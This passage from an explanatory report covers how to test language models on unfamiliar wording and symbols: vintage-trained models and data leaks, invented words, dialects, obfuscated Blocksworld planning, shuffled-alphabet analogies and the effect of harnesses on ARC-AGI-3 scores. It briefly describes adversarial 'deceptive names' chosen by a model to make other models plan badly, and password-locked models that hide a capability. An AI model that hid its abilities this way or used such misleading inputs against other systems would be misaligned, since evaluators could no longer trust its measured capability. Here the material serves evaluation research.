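This correctly turns *c* back into *x*. Levine and colleagues say the result suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Ciphers that shift the alphabet are ancient, so talkie could have read about them. The test may have shown that it can apply an old idea in a new notation.

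A less impressive explanation is that the model may have copied the example in the prompt with small random changes. The answer differs from that text by one character, a minus in place of a plus. A model that made this swap in only 2% of its attempts would probably solve the problem at least once in 100 attempts. The swap also depends on the programming language. In Python, the remainder of −3 divided by 26 is 23, but in some other languages it is −3, and the same edit would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet.

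The number of correct attempts would help decide between these explanations, but Levine and colleagues don't report it. An evaluator could also keep the same encoder and ask for a function that applies the shift twice. The correct answer would then change the 5 to a 10. If the model changed the plus to a minus as often as before, its original success would be poor evidence that it understood decoding.

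The failures show that this model could not learn Python from a few examples well enough to write longer programs. They are weak evidence about its reasoning, because a few examples can teach only a small part of a programming language.

### Facts from after the cutoff

A correct answer to an unfamiliar question is evidence of ability only if that answer was absent from the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with signs of later origin, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The released model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

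These leaks often come from errors in library records. Luo and colleagues found that a journal's recorded date may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. Through such volumes, TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books from before 1840, using software that dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

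One way to look for leaks is to measure surprisal, or how improbable a text is under the model, for events before and after the cutoff. Liu did this with the corrected model. Relative to a modern model, its surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, as expected if its training text contained little about the later period. But this test can miss small leaks. A search of the training text found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a medical editor working in 1924.

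Little text from after 1930 seems to have leaked into talkie's training data. When Luo and colleagues asked the tuned version about 1,025 events from after that year, it showed some knowledge of about nine (0.9%) and never gave both the right year and correct further details. A few leaked facts about the United Nations would not help the model write Python. Leaks matter much more when an evaluator tests whether a model can predict an event or rediscover a theory, because a single leaked page could contain the answer.

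### Asking about a discovery without giving it away

Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has built a model for experiments of this kind. His model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model that he trained first on general text from before 1900 and then on physics texts from the same period. He made a separate base model because the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some later text. In later stages, he trained the model on instructions and with a form of reinforcement learning that he calls "discovery RL".

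Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether such a model can work out that light carries energy in separate packets. The word "photon" was absent from the model's training data, so a question that uses it will be unintelligible to the model, but defining the word would reveal the answer.

The evaluator could instead describe the evidence in the language of the 1890s. Light falling on a metal plate can drive electric charge out of it. Brighter light drives out more charge but does not give each particle more energy, while light of a higher frequency does. The evaluator would then ask the system what this implies about light.

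This question contains no modern terms, but whoever wrote it still helped the model a lot by picking out the few observations that matter from everything known about light and electricity. Physicists established some of these observations only after 1900, and part of Einstein's achievement in 1905 was seeing that they mattered. A right answer would show that the model can draw the conclusion from well-chosen evidence, which is a narrower ability than making the discovery.

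Marking the answer is also difficult. A model might reply that light consists of particles because it has read Isaac Newton, who proposed this two centuries earlier for other reasons. A marker who knows modern physics might count that as a rediscovery. To be convincing, the answer should include something specific to the new theory, such as Einstein's rule that the maximum energy of an escaping particle is

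$$E = h\nu - W$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light, $h$ is a constant and $W$ is the energy needed to escape from the metal. The evaluator could also ask a second version of the question in which brighter light does give each particle more energy. A model that still answers "particles" is probably reciting Newton.

If rewards depend on how closely an answer matches modern physics, reinforcement learning can also lead the model to the theory step by step, even though no document states it. The evaluator would then need to test the model on discoveries that played no part in the rewards.

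### Keeping only known words, or inventing new ones

Rare words cause the same difficulty for models trained on very little text. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears than to the amount used to train a commercial model. The organisers removed any test item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the smaller of the two training sets, which has 10 million words, so that a model would not fail a grammar question because one of the nouns was absent from its training text.

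This rule is easy to apply and treats all the entrants alike, but a model that has seen a word twice may still not know it. A model trained on the larger set will usually have seen the same word more often, so vocabulary can still affect the comparison. The filter also limits the test to fairly common words, which does little harm when testing whether verbs agree with their subjects but would ruin a test of vocabulary.

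Invented words are equally new to every test-taker. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a small creature, told them it was a "wug", and asked what two of them would be called. A child who answers "wugs" must be applying a rule, because nobody has said the word to them before. The question no longer works on most language models, because the web has many discussions of wugs. A vintage model should never have seen the word, but an evaluator testing a modern model has to make up a new one.

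An invented word can also test whether a model learns from what it has just read, if the evaluator supplies a definition. An evaluator might write that a "florp" is a metal pan with a lid, and then ask whether a florp would float when filled with sand. If the model fails, the evaluator should ask the same question about a saucepan. If the model gets that wrong too, it may lack the relevant knowledge of physics. Otherwise, the new word probably caused the failure.

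An invented word can't be used to test what a model knows about a real thing. If a question replaces "limewater" with "florp" and gives no definition, even a chemist couldn't answer it. An invented word may also contain hints, as "florpium" does by sounding like a metal, because many metals have names ending in "-ium".

### Dialects and less-written languages

Millions of people speak dialects and languages that are rare in training text. A model may do worse on a mathematics problem in one of them because the translation is faulty, because the model can't read the language well, or because it reasons less well in it.

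Even small differences in how a test is written can distort its results. Before measuring surprisal, Liu converted the test texts to the characters and punctuation used in the model's training text. Without the conversion, the measured difference between later and earlier events was 34% instead of 38%, though the content was the same. Liu also points out that the questions in ACLUE, a benchmark of Classical Chinese, are in Modern Chinese. A model trained only on old books could therefore fail a question about a text it reads well.

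With a living language, the evaluator can ask speakers to check the test problems. In an invented example, a model solves 160 of 200 problems in standard English but only 124 of their translations into a dialect. Speakers of the dialect then find that 30 of the translations are ambiguous or have the wrong meaning.

| Problems | Solved in standard English | Solved in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with faulty translations | 24 | 6 |
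| 170 with sound translations | 136 | 118 |
| All 200 | 160 | 124 |

The model lost 36 marks, 18 of them on faulty translations. On the sound translations, its accuracy still fell from 80% to 69%. This remaining loss is evidence that the model has difficulty with the dialect, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty is in reading or in reasoning.

The evaluator could ask the model to translate each problem into standard English before solving it, and have speakers of the dialect check the translations. If most translations are accurate and the model's score returns to about 80%, the model could read the dialect but did not reason well in it. If the translations are often wrong, difficulty reading the dialect is at least part of the cause. A speaker who has not seen the original English problems can also translate the dialect versions back into English, to check that they kept the original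 meaning.

The evaluator should also ask speakers to solve the translated problems. Some languages have little written mathematics, so a translator may have to coin a word for "denominator". That word would be new to both the model and the speakers, and the evaluator could see from the speakers' mistakes how much difficulty it adds.

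## What happens when familiar words and symbols are replaced by new ones?

An evaluator can test any model on new words, whatever its training text contains, by renaming the things in a problem and keeping the logic the same. Researchers call this obfuscation. It suits planning problems well because a program can check whether a plan works regardless of what names are used.

### One problem in two vocabularies

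Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in research on planning. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange them. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one. It can lift a block only when it is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of the block.

Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 benchmark PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises Blocksworld by renaming its actions and the facts about its blocks. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on top of another "craves" it. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", a block in the hand has "pain", and an empty hand is "harmony".

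*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-block problem in both vocabularies. Blocks A and B start on the table, and block C starts on A. The goal is to have A on C and B on A. In the new words, the goal is that A craves C and B craves A.

| Step | Ordinary words | New words | What the step makes true, in the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
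| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | Pain C, province A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | Province C, planet C, harmony |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | Pain A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C | A craves C, province A, harmony |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B | Pain B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A | B craves A, province B, harmony |

Anyone who has handled blocks can see that C has to come off A first, but a solver given the new words has to work backwards from the rules. Only overcoming A from C makes A crave C, and that requires pain A and province C. To get pain A, the solver must attack A, which requires province A, planet A and harmony. Planet A and harmony are true at the start, but province A is not. Feasting C from A makes province A true but ends harmony and province C, and succumbing C restores both. The solver can then attack A and overcome A from C to complete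 the plan.

The two prompts differ in more than their vocabulary. The ordinary one explains the rules in sentences about hands and tables, while the obfuscated one lists which facts must be true before each action and which facts the action changes. "Overcome A from C" is also odd English for putting A on top of C. A lower score on Mystery Blocksworld therefore doesn't measure the effect of the new names alone.

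### From near-total failure to small losses

According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, Valmeekam's group found in 2024 that instruction-tuned models solved almost no Mystery Blocksworld problems, while early reasoning models solved 20% to 30%. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested instruction-tuned models on 300 four-block puzzles. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate fell from 40% on the ordinary version to 2% on the obfuscated one, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's fell from 38% to zero. Several influential studies concluded from failures like these that language models could not plan and were only matching familiar patterns of words.

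A cleaner experiment on an older model confirms that names matter. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems in five versions, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless strings each time. The model solved 67.5% with the original names and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, so the names must have caused any real drop, but the size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 problems.

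The model attempted every problem, but more of its plans contained actions that were badly written or that the rules did not allow at that point. Some of the badly written actions may have come from miscopying strange strings rather than from poor planning. The checker also rejected any plan that used a name from outside the renamed problem.

Recent models lose much less on far harder tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing game) and transport. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, while those in PlanBench have at most five.

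The models received the rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string. The table includes results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a 2026 revision of the paper.

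| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, treats names as arbitrary labels, so changing them doesn't affect its performance. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu. At least the strongest language models, then, no longer fail at planning when names lose their meaning.

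How well a model plans doesn't fully determine how much new names lower its score. GPT-5 solved 44 more of the ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lost more than twice as large a share of them after the renaming. Small differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings, and it is hard to see why random strings would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks could also be partly noise.

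A model might also do well on an obfuscated task because it recognises the puzzle behind the new names. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for this. The model consistently identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure, and never identified the other four. With obfuscation, its score fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of its success, unless it often recognised a domain without saying so in its reasoning.

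Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have failed some tasks only because it ran out of tokens, and renaming would probably have hurt its performance more under a lower limit.

### How a model learns new meanings while it reasons

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied what happens during this extra reasoning in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It solved 96% of the ordinary four-block puzzles and about a third of the obfuscated ones, and its reasoning grew from an average of about 3,600 tokens to 16,200. They then wrote 14 more sets of replacement names. Excluding one set made of random strings, accuracy ranged from 5% to about 47%, although the puzzles were the same.

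At each of its layers, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, which depends on the surrounding text. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the representations of each action's name over a short stretch of reasoning. They then subtracted the average for all four actions:

$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}$$

Here $r_a$ is the average representation of action $a$, and the sum runs over all four actions. The result, $\tilde{r}_a$, captures what distinguishes one action, such as picking up, from the other three.

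"Attack" means pick up in one set of names, and "illuminate" means pick up in another. As QwQ reasoned, its representations of these two words became more alike, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. By then the model had typically stopped examining actions one at a time and begun to chain them together. The representations also came to resemble those it formed when solving ordinary Blocksworld. The model seems to infer each word's role from the rules and represent the word accordingly.

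QwQ's base model probably had this capacity before reasoning training, because its representations converged in nearly the same way when it was given QwQ's reasoning as input. The training added a tendency to write enough text for the convergence to happen.

These similarities could be a by-product of reasoning that plays no part in solving the puzzle. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in the reasoning on other puzzles. Wherever an action or fact appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed its current representation $h$ with the late one, $v$:

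$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

The researchers then rescaled $h'$ to the same overall size as $h$. Accuracy on the original Mystery Blocksworld names rose by up to 11 percentage points, but this is the best result from four layers, so chance has probably inflated it. Averaged over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 points, and the evidence for them is weak because the researchers tried several layers and kinds of insertion.

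In another test, subtracting the adapted representations during the reasoning lowered accuracy by two to three points more than subtracting mismatched ones did. The experiments suggest that the adapted representations help QwQ solve the puzzles, but don't show that they account for much of the gap between 96% and a third. However, a crude insertion into a model that goes on reasoning for thousands of tokens might miss much of their effect.

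### Why misleading words can do more harm than nonsense

Some of QwQ's results show how much the choice of replacement words matters. The facts' names changed too, but the table lists only the actions.

| Replacements for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
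| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

If "release" means pick up, the word's ordinary meaning suggests that the block has just left the hand. That meaning conflicts with the rule in the prompt each time the model writes the word in its reasoning, a problem that "flixate" avoids because it has no ordinary meaning. The gardening words may cause errors for the same reason, since planting normally puts something down and harvesting takes it up, but the puzzle reverses these roles. In another experiment, adding random noise to the model's early layers slightly raised accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the ordinary meanings.

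Opposite meanings can't explain every low score, because accuracy was also just 5% in a set where the new words reasonably described the actions ("connect" meant stack and "disconnect" meant unstack). Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the model finds it harder to set aside the ordinary meanings of words that are strongly related to one another. That fits the results for the gardening words but not for the cooking words, which are also related, yet accuracy with them was about the same as with nonsense.

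QwQ scored highest with the random strings because it recognised the puzzle. Its reasoning identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that some version of the obfuscated puzzle was in its training data. Random strings are therefore not always the hardest replacement, and Corrêa and colleagues might have found larger losses with misleading words.

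Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared random English words with names that a language model had chosen to deceive other models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 56% with random words and 33% with deceptive names. On a task about finding a key and unlocking a door, the figures were 83%, 73% and 14%. Deceptive names were only slightly harder than random words for OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems with deceptive names and 44% with random words. The deceptive names are close to a worst case, and ordinary users are unlikely to choose them.

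Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 what the deceptive names stood for in a task about reaching an object. It usually worked this out, and it planned well when they restated the task using its translations, but it often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time. Qwen3-VL-8B had the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, with pictures of mathematics problems.

### A dispute over shuffled alphabets

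The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string problems to study analogy. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

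Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss such problems, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar examples. They tested it with a shuffled alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a*, and with problems that skip a letter. In this alphabet, *b* comes two places after *k*, and *a* comes two places after *r*, so if *x y l k* changes to *x y l b*, then *t n j r* should change to *t n j a*.

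GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of problems of this kind in four of the six types, while 121 students remained highly accurate. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that these can be solved by deleting or rearranging the given letters, without finding a new one. Early in 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar decline on problems with shuffled alphabets.

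The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, answered both criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary task demand. To find the letter two places after *r*, the solver has to locate *r* in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models were known to count badly. So a failure could reflect poor counting rather than an inability to reason by analogy.

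Researchers gave letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, *q a h v* changed to *q a h m*, and GPT-4 had to change *k w b f* in the same way. It wrote code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and correctly answered *k w b t*. Nobody had told it to use code this way. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without code, but not with it. It did about as well on a second shuffled alphabet made for the study, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

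The experiment does not isolate the effect of counting, though. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only the answer. With code, it usually wrote out its reasoning too, which might have raised its score even without running a program. The code version also attempted only 120 problems and got 50 wrong, for an accuracy of about 58%. With so few problems, the lack of a significant difference between GPT-4 and people does not show that they were equally good.

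Of the model's 50 wrong answers, 23 were reasonable because they followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting. But it also failed nine of ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter. It didn't look up the letters' positions in the example, and treated the next letter as if it followed directly. Webb and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulty with counting. A critic could reply that noticing the skipped letter is part of working out the analogy.

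Later in 2024, Lewis and Mitchell published a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with evidence relevant to the counting objection. They moved two to 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made alphabets out of other symbols. They first asked the models to name the letter or symbol just before or after a given one in the new alphabet, which the models could generally do.

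The simplest analogies in the study used steps of one place, so they required little counting. People solved 75% of them and GPT-4 solved 45%. People's accuracy stayed roughly the same when the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell, most with symbols. These results weaken the counting objection but do not refute it, because naming the next letter is easier than finding it while also working out the analogy, and these models had to answer without written reasoning. Testing a version of GPT-4 that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have distinguished between the two explanations, but neither paper includes such a test.

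On problems with a further complication, such as a reversed sequence, people averaged 36%, and they too did substantially worse when symbols replaced the letters.

In another part of the study, new symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. GPT-4 solved 81% of the original matrices and 79% of those with symbols instead of digits. The symbol version left out patterns of increasing or decreasing digits, so a solver only had to see which symbols were the same. The letter-string problems also required learning the order of the symbols, so GPT-4 may have had more trouble with the new order than with the new symbols themselves. When the missing cell in a digit matrix could be anywhere in the grid instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 48%, while people scored 77%. All the models in this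 dispute date from early 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how current reasoning models would do.

### Is coping with new symbols part of the ability?

The best argument that it is part of the ability comes from logic. Whether a plan works depends on the rules, whatever the names are. If $F(x)$ is the plan a system produces for problem $x$, and $\sigma$ is a renaming, a system that follows only the rules should satisfy

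$$F(\sigma(x)) = \sigma(F(x))$$

Renaming the problem and then planning should give the same result as planning and then renaming the plan. The planner Scorpion Maidu meets this condition. A language model that solves a problem only under its ordinary names must be relying on something besides the rules, and it may fail when a factory describes its machines with part numbers. The students who tried the shuffled alphabet adapted quickly, as one would expect if they had grasped the relation between the strings and not just a familiar sequence of letters.

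But people don't meet this condition either. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers but correctly when it is about who may drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. Few would conclude from the first result that people cannot reason. Webb and colleagues add that a model may have one skill but lack another that usually goes with it in people, so a test of analogy should not depend on counting.

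Relying on the meaning of words can also help. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on problems where the goal and the actions used different words. For example, a goal might require something to be "heated" when the available action was "toast". A planner that treats every name as an arbitrary label cannot tell that toasting something heats it. The planning program Fast Downward solved 44% of such problems in one benchmark and none in another, while a system that combined a language model with a plan checker solved 98% to 100%.

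Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims about a system.

| Claim | Is coping with new names part of it? | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| It plans well from ordinary descriptions | No | Score with ordinary names |
| It plans well from any rules a user supplies | Yes | Score with new names |
| It plans well once it knows what the names mean | No | Score with new names and a translation |

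In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 57% of the tasks with ordinary names and 42% with random strings. The 57% figure applies to the first claim and the 42% figure to the second. The 15-point difference is a real weakness if the claim is about any rules a user supplies. If the claim is about planning once the names are clear, the difference may be construct-irrelevant variance, and an evaluator would need a test that includes a translation to find out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks with random strings, a result that is easier to interpret because success in that format supports all three claims.

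The letter-string dispute seems easier to resolve when its two claims are separated. In 2023 Webb and colleagues credited GPT-3 with "a very general capacity" to find and apply relations. A capacity that general should extend to a new alphabet, so Hodel and West's results count against the claim. The 2024 reply mainly defends the narrower claim that a model can carry a relation from one string to another if it has a reliable way to find the positions of the letters. GPT-4's results with code support this claim, although written reasoning may have contributed to them. Evaluators should choose which claim to test before running the test. Otherwise, they can too easily treat handling new symbols as part of the ability if the model succeeds, but as an unfair demand if it fails.

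The same choice arises when a question keeps the familiar words and changes the facts. Suppose an evaluator describes an invented world in which every dropped object falls at a steady 4 metres per second, and asks how far a stone falls in 3 seconds. The answer is 12 metres. A model that ignores the description and applies the real law of falling bodies will answer about 44 metres:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times 3^2 \approx 44$$

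The answer of 44 shows that the model can apply some physics and do the arithmetic, but did not reason from the premise it was given. Luria's villager similarly answered from the bears he had seen. The error hardly matters to a claim that the model can predict how real objects fall, because the invented law is a distraction from that ability. It does count against a claim that the model can work out the consequences of rules it has not seen before, as a designer testing a new game would want, because that requires following the invented law.

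## How can an ability hidden by the question's form be brought out?

When a model fails an unfamiliar question, an evaluator can change the conditions and ask again. Researchers call this elicitation when the aim is to get the system's best possible performance. The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest. Stronger methods can remove obstacles that weaker ones leave, but they are also more likely to supply part of the ability being tested.

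| Method | Obstacle it removes | What it might add |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Not knowing what the question asks for | Hints about the solution |
| Worked examples | Not knowing the layout or the range of answers | A rule that the model can copy |
| Room to reason | Too little computation | Nothing from outside, but answers take longer |
| Tools | A weak supporting skill, such as counting | The tool's own ability |
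| A suitable harness | Lost memory, or an interface unlike the one the system was trained for | Strategies that the harness's designers worked out |
| Further training | An unfamiliar format, or a habit of responding in some other way | Knowledge and skills from the training data |

### Instructions and worked examples

If a prompt gives a model too much help, success is weak evidence of the model's ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore say that a model possesses a capability only if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, a prompt for translating single words from French may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. The list of common mistakes that Corrêa and colleagues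 gave to their planning models is a borderline case, because it offered advice on planning but revealed nothing about any particular task.

Worked examples can show a model things that are awkward to put into instructions. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested what models learn from them. They gave 12 language models, including GPT-3, few-shot prompts for classification and multiple-choice tasks, and replaced the answers in the examples with random ones. A prompt might show several film reviews, each marked positive or negative at random. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points compared with correct examples, and it stayed well above accuracy with no examples.

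The random examples still showed the models which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format a reply. Accuracy generally fell further when Min and colleagues removed one of these cues, for instance by using unrelated English words as the answers. The models could already judge a review, and the examples mostly showed them how to express that judgement as an answer.

Later work qualified this conclusion. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues found in 2022 that correct labels mattered much more in some tasks and set-ups than in others. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that every favourable review in the examples was labelled negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but the largest models followed it, and their accuracy against the true labels fell below chance. A large model can therefore learn both a format and a new rule from a prompt.

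Examples meant to teach only the format should therefore not demonstrate the tested skill. Corrêa and colleagues partly did this by taking their two solved examples from other planning domains. If a question depends on an invented rule, solved examples that use the same rule may give it away.

### Reasoning and tools

Giving the model more room to reason is the least controversial kind of help, because the model produces all the reasoning itself. It can also make a large difference, as Verma's length limits showed.

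Results are harder to interpret when the system uses tools. A calculator removes an obstacle in a physics test but supplies the answers in an arithmetic test. When GPT-4 used code to find letters' positions in a shuffled alphabet, the two sides disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability being tested.

In some tasks, however, making the tool takes most of the skill. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes a run in which the model could write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also checked its programs' predictions against what happened in the game. It could not have written these programs without working out at least some of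 the rules. The foundation still treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

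These percentages are not shares of games won. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the number that a typical successful person took. A system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A system can therefore lose marks by failing to finish a game or by wandering about before it does.

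The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. It shows the model the game and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it grows long (compaction).

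OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded all of GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra found a larger effect.

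| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best of several scores is usually a little too high, but that hardly matters here because all six Provider Adapter scores are above 96%. In the bottom row, with reasoning effort set to none, Astra's score still rose by more than 61 points, even though it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that rise probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handled the record of the game. This is a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't report a run with only one of the two features.

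ARC Prize reports the Standard score to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, makes the second argument more broadly in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He sees no reason why a general system should need special help with a new task that ordinary people can solve without instructions or tools.

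An early experiment supports his worry about special help. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and that the model could perceive the games well enough through the plain interface.

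This is a good reason to distrust a harness that contains strategies for the games, but a poor reason to distrust the Provider Adapter, which manages the model's memory and, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no strategies. OpenAI says it uses the same kinds of features in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, so they are not special help for one benchmark.

Comparison with people is another reason to prefer the Provider Adapter. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. But a person who makes a move in a puzzle game usually remembers why. A model loses that memory when the harness discards its reasoning, and notes replace it only if the model writes good ones.

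The 99.9% is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games. The 62.7% measures whether it can do so while also deciding what to write down before it loses the rest. Deciding what to record is a useful skill, and some future system may be better at it, but it is an auxiliary demand if the claim is about learning new games. The 62.7% is still the right figure for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize has tested only on the Standard harness. Sol's 7.8% came from that harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared it with the 99.9%.

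The boundary between a model and its harness also moves, so a feature that counts as outside help may later become part of the system. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique for GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

### Training models whose hidden ability is known

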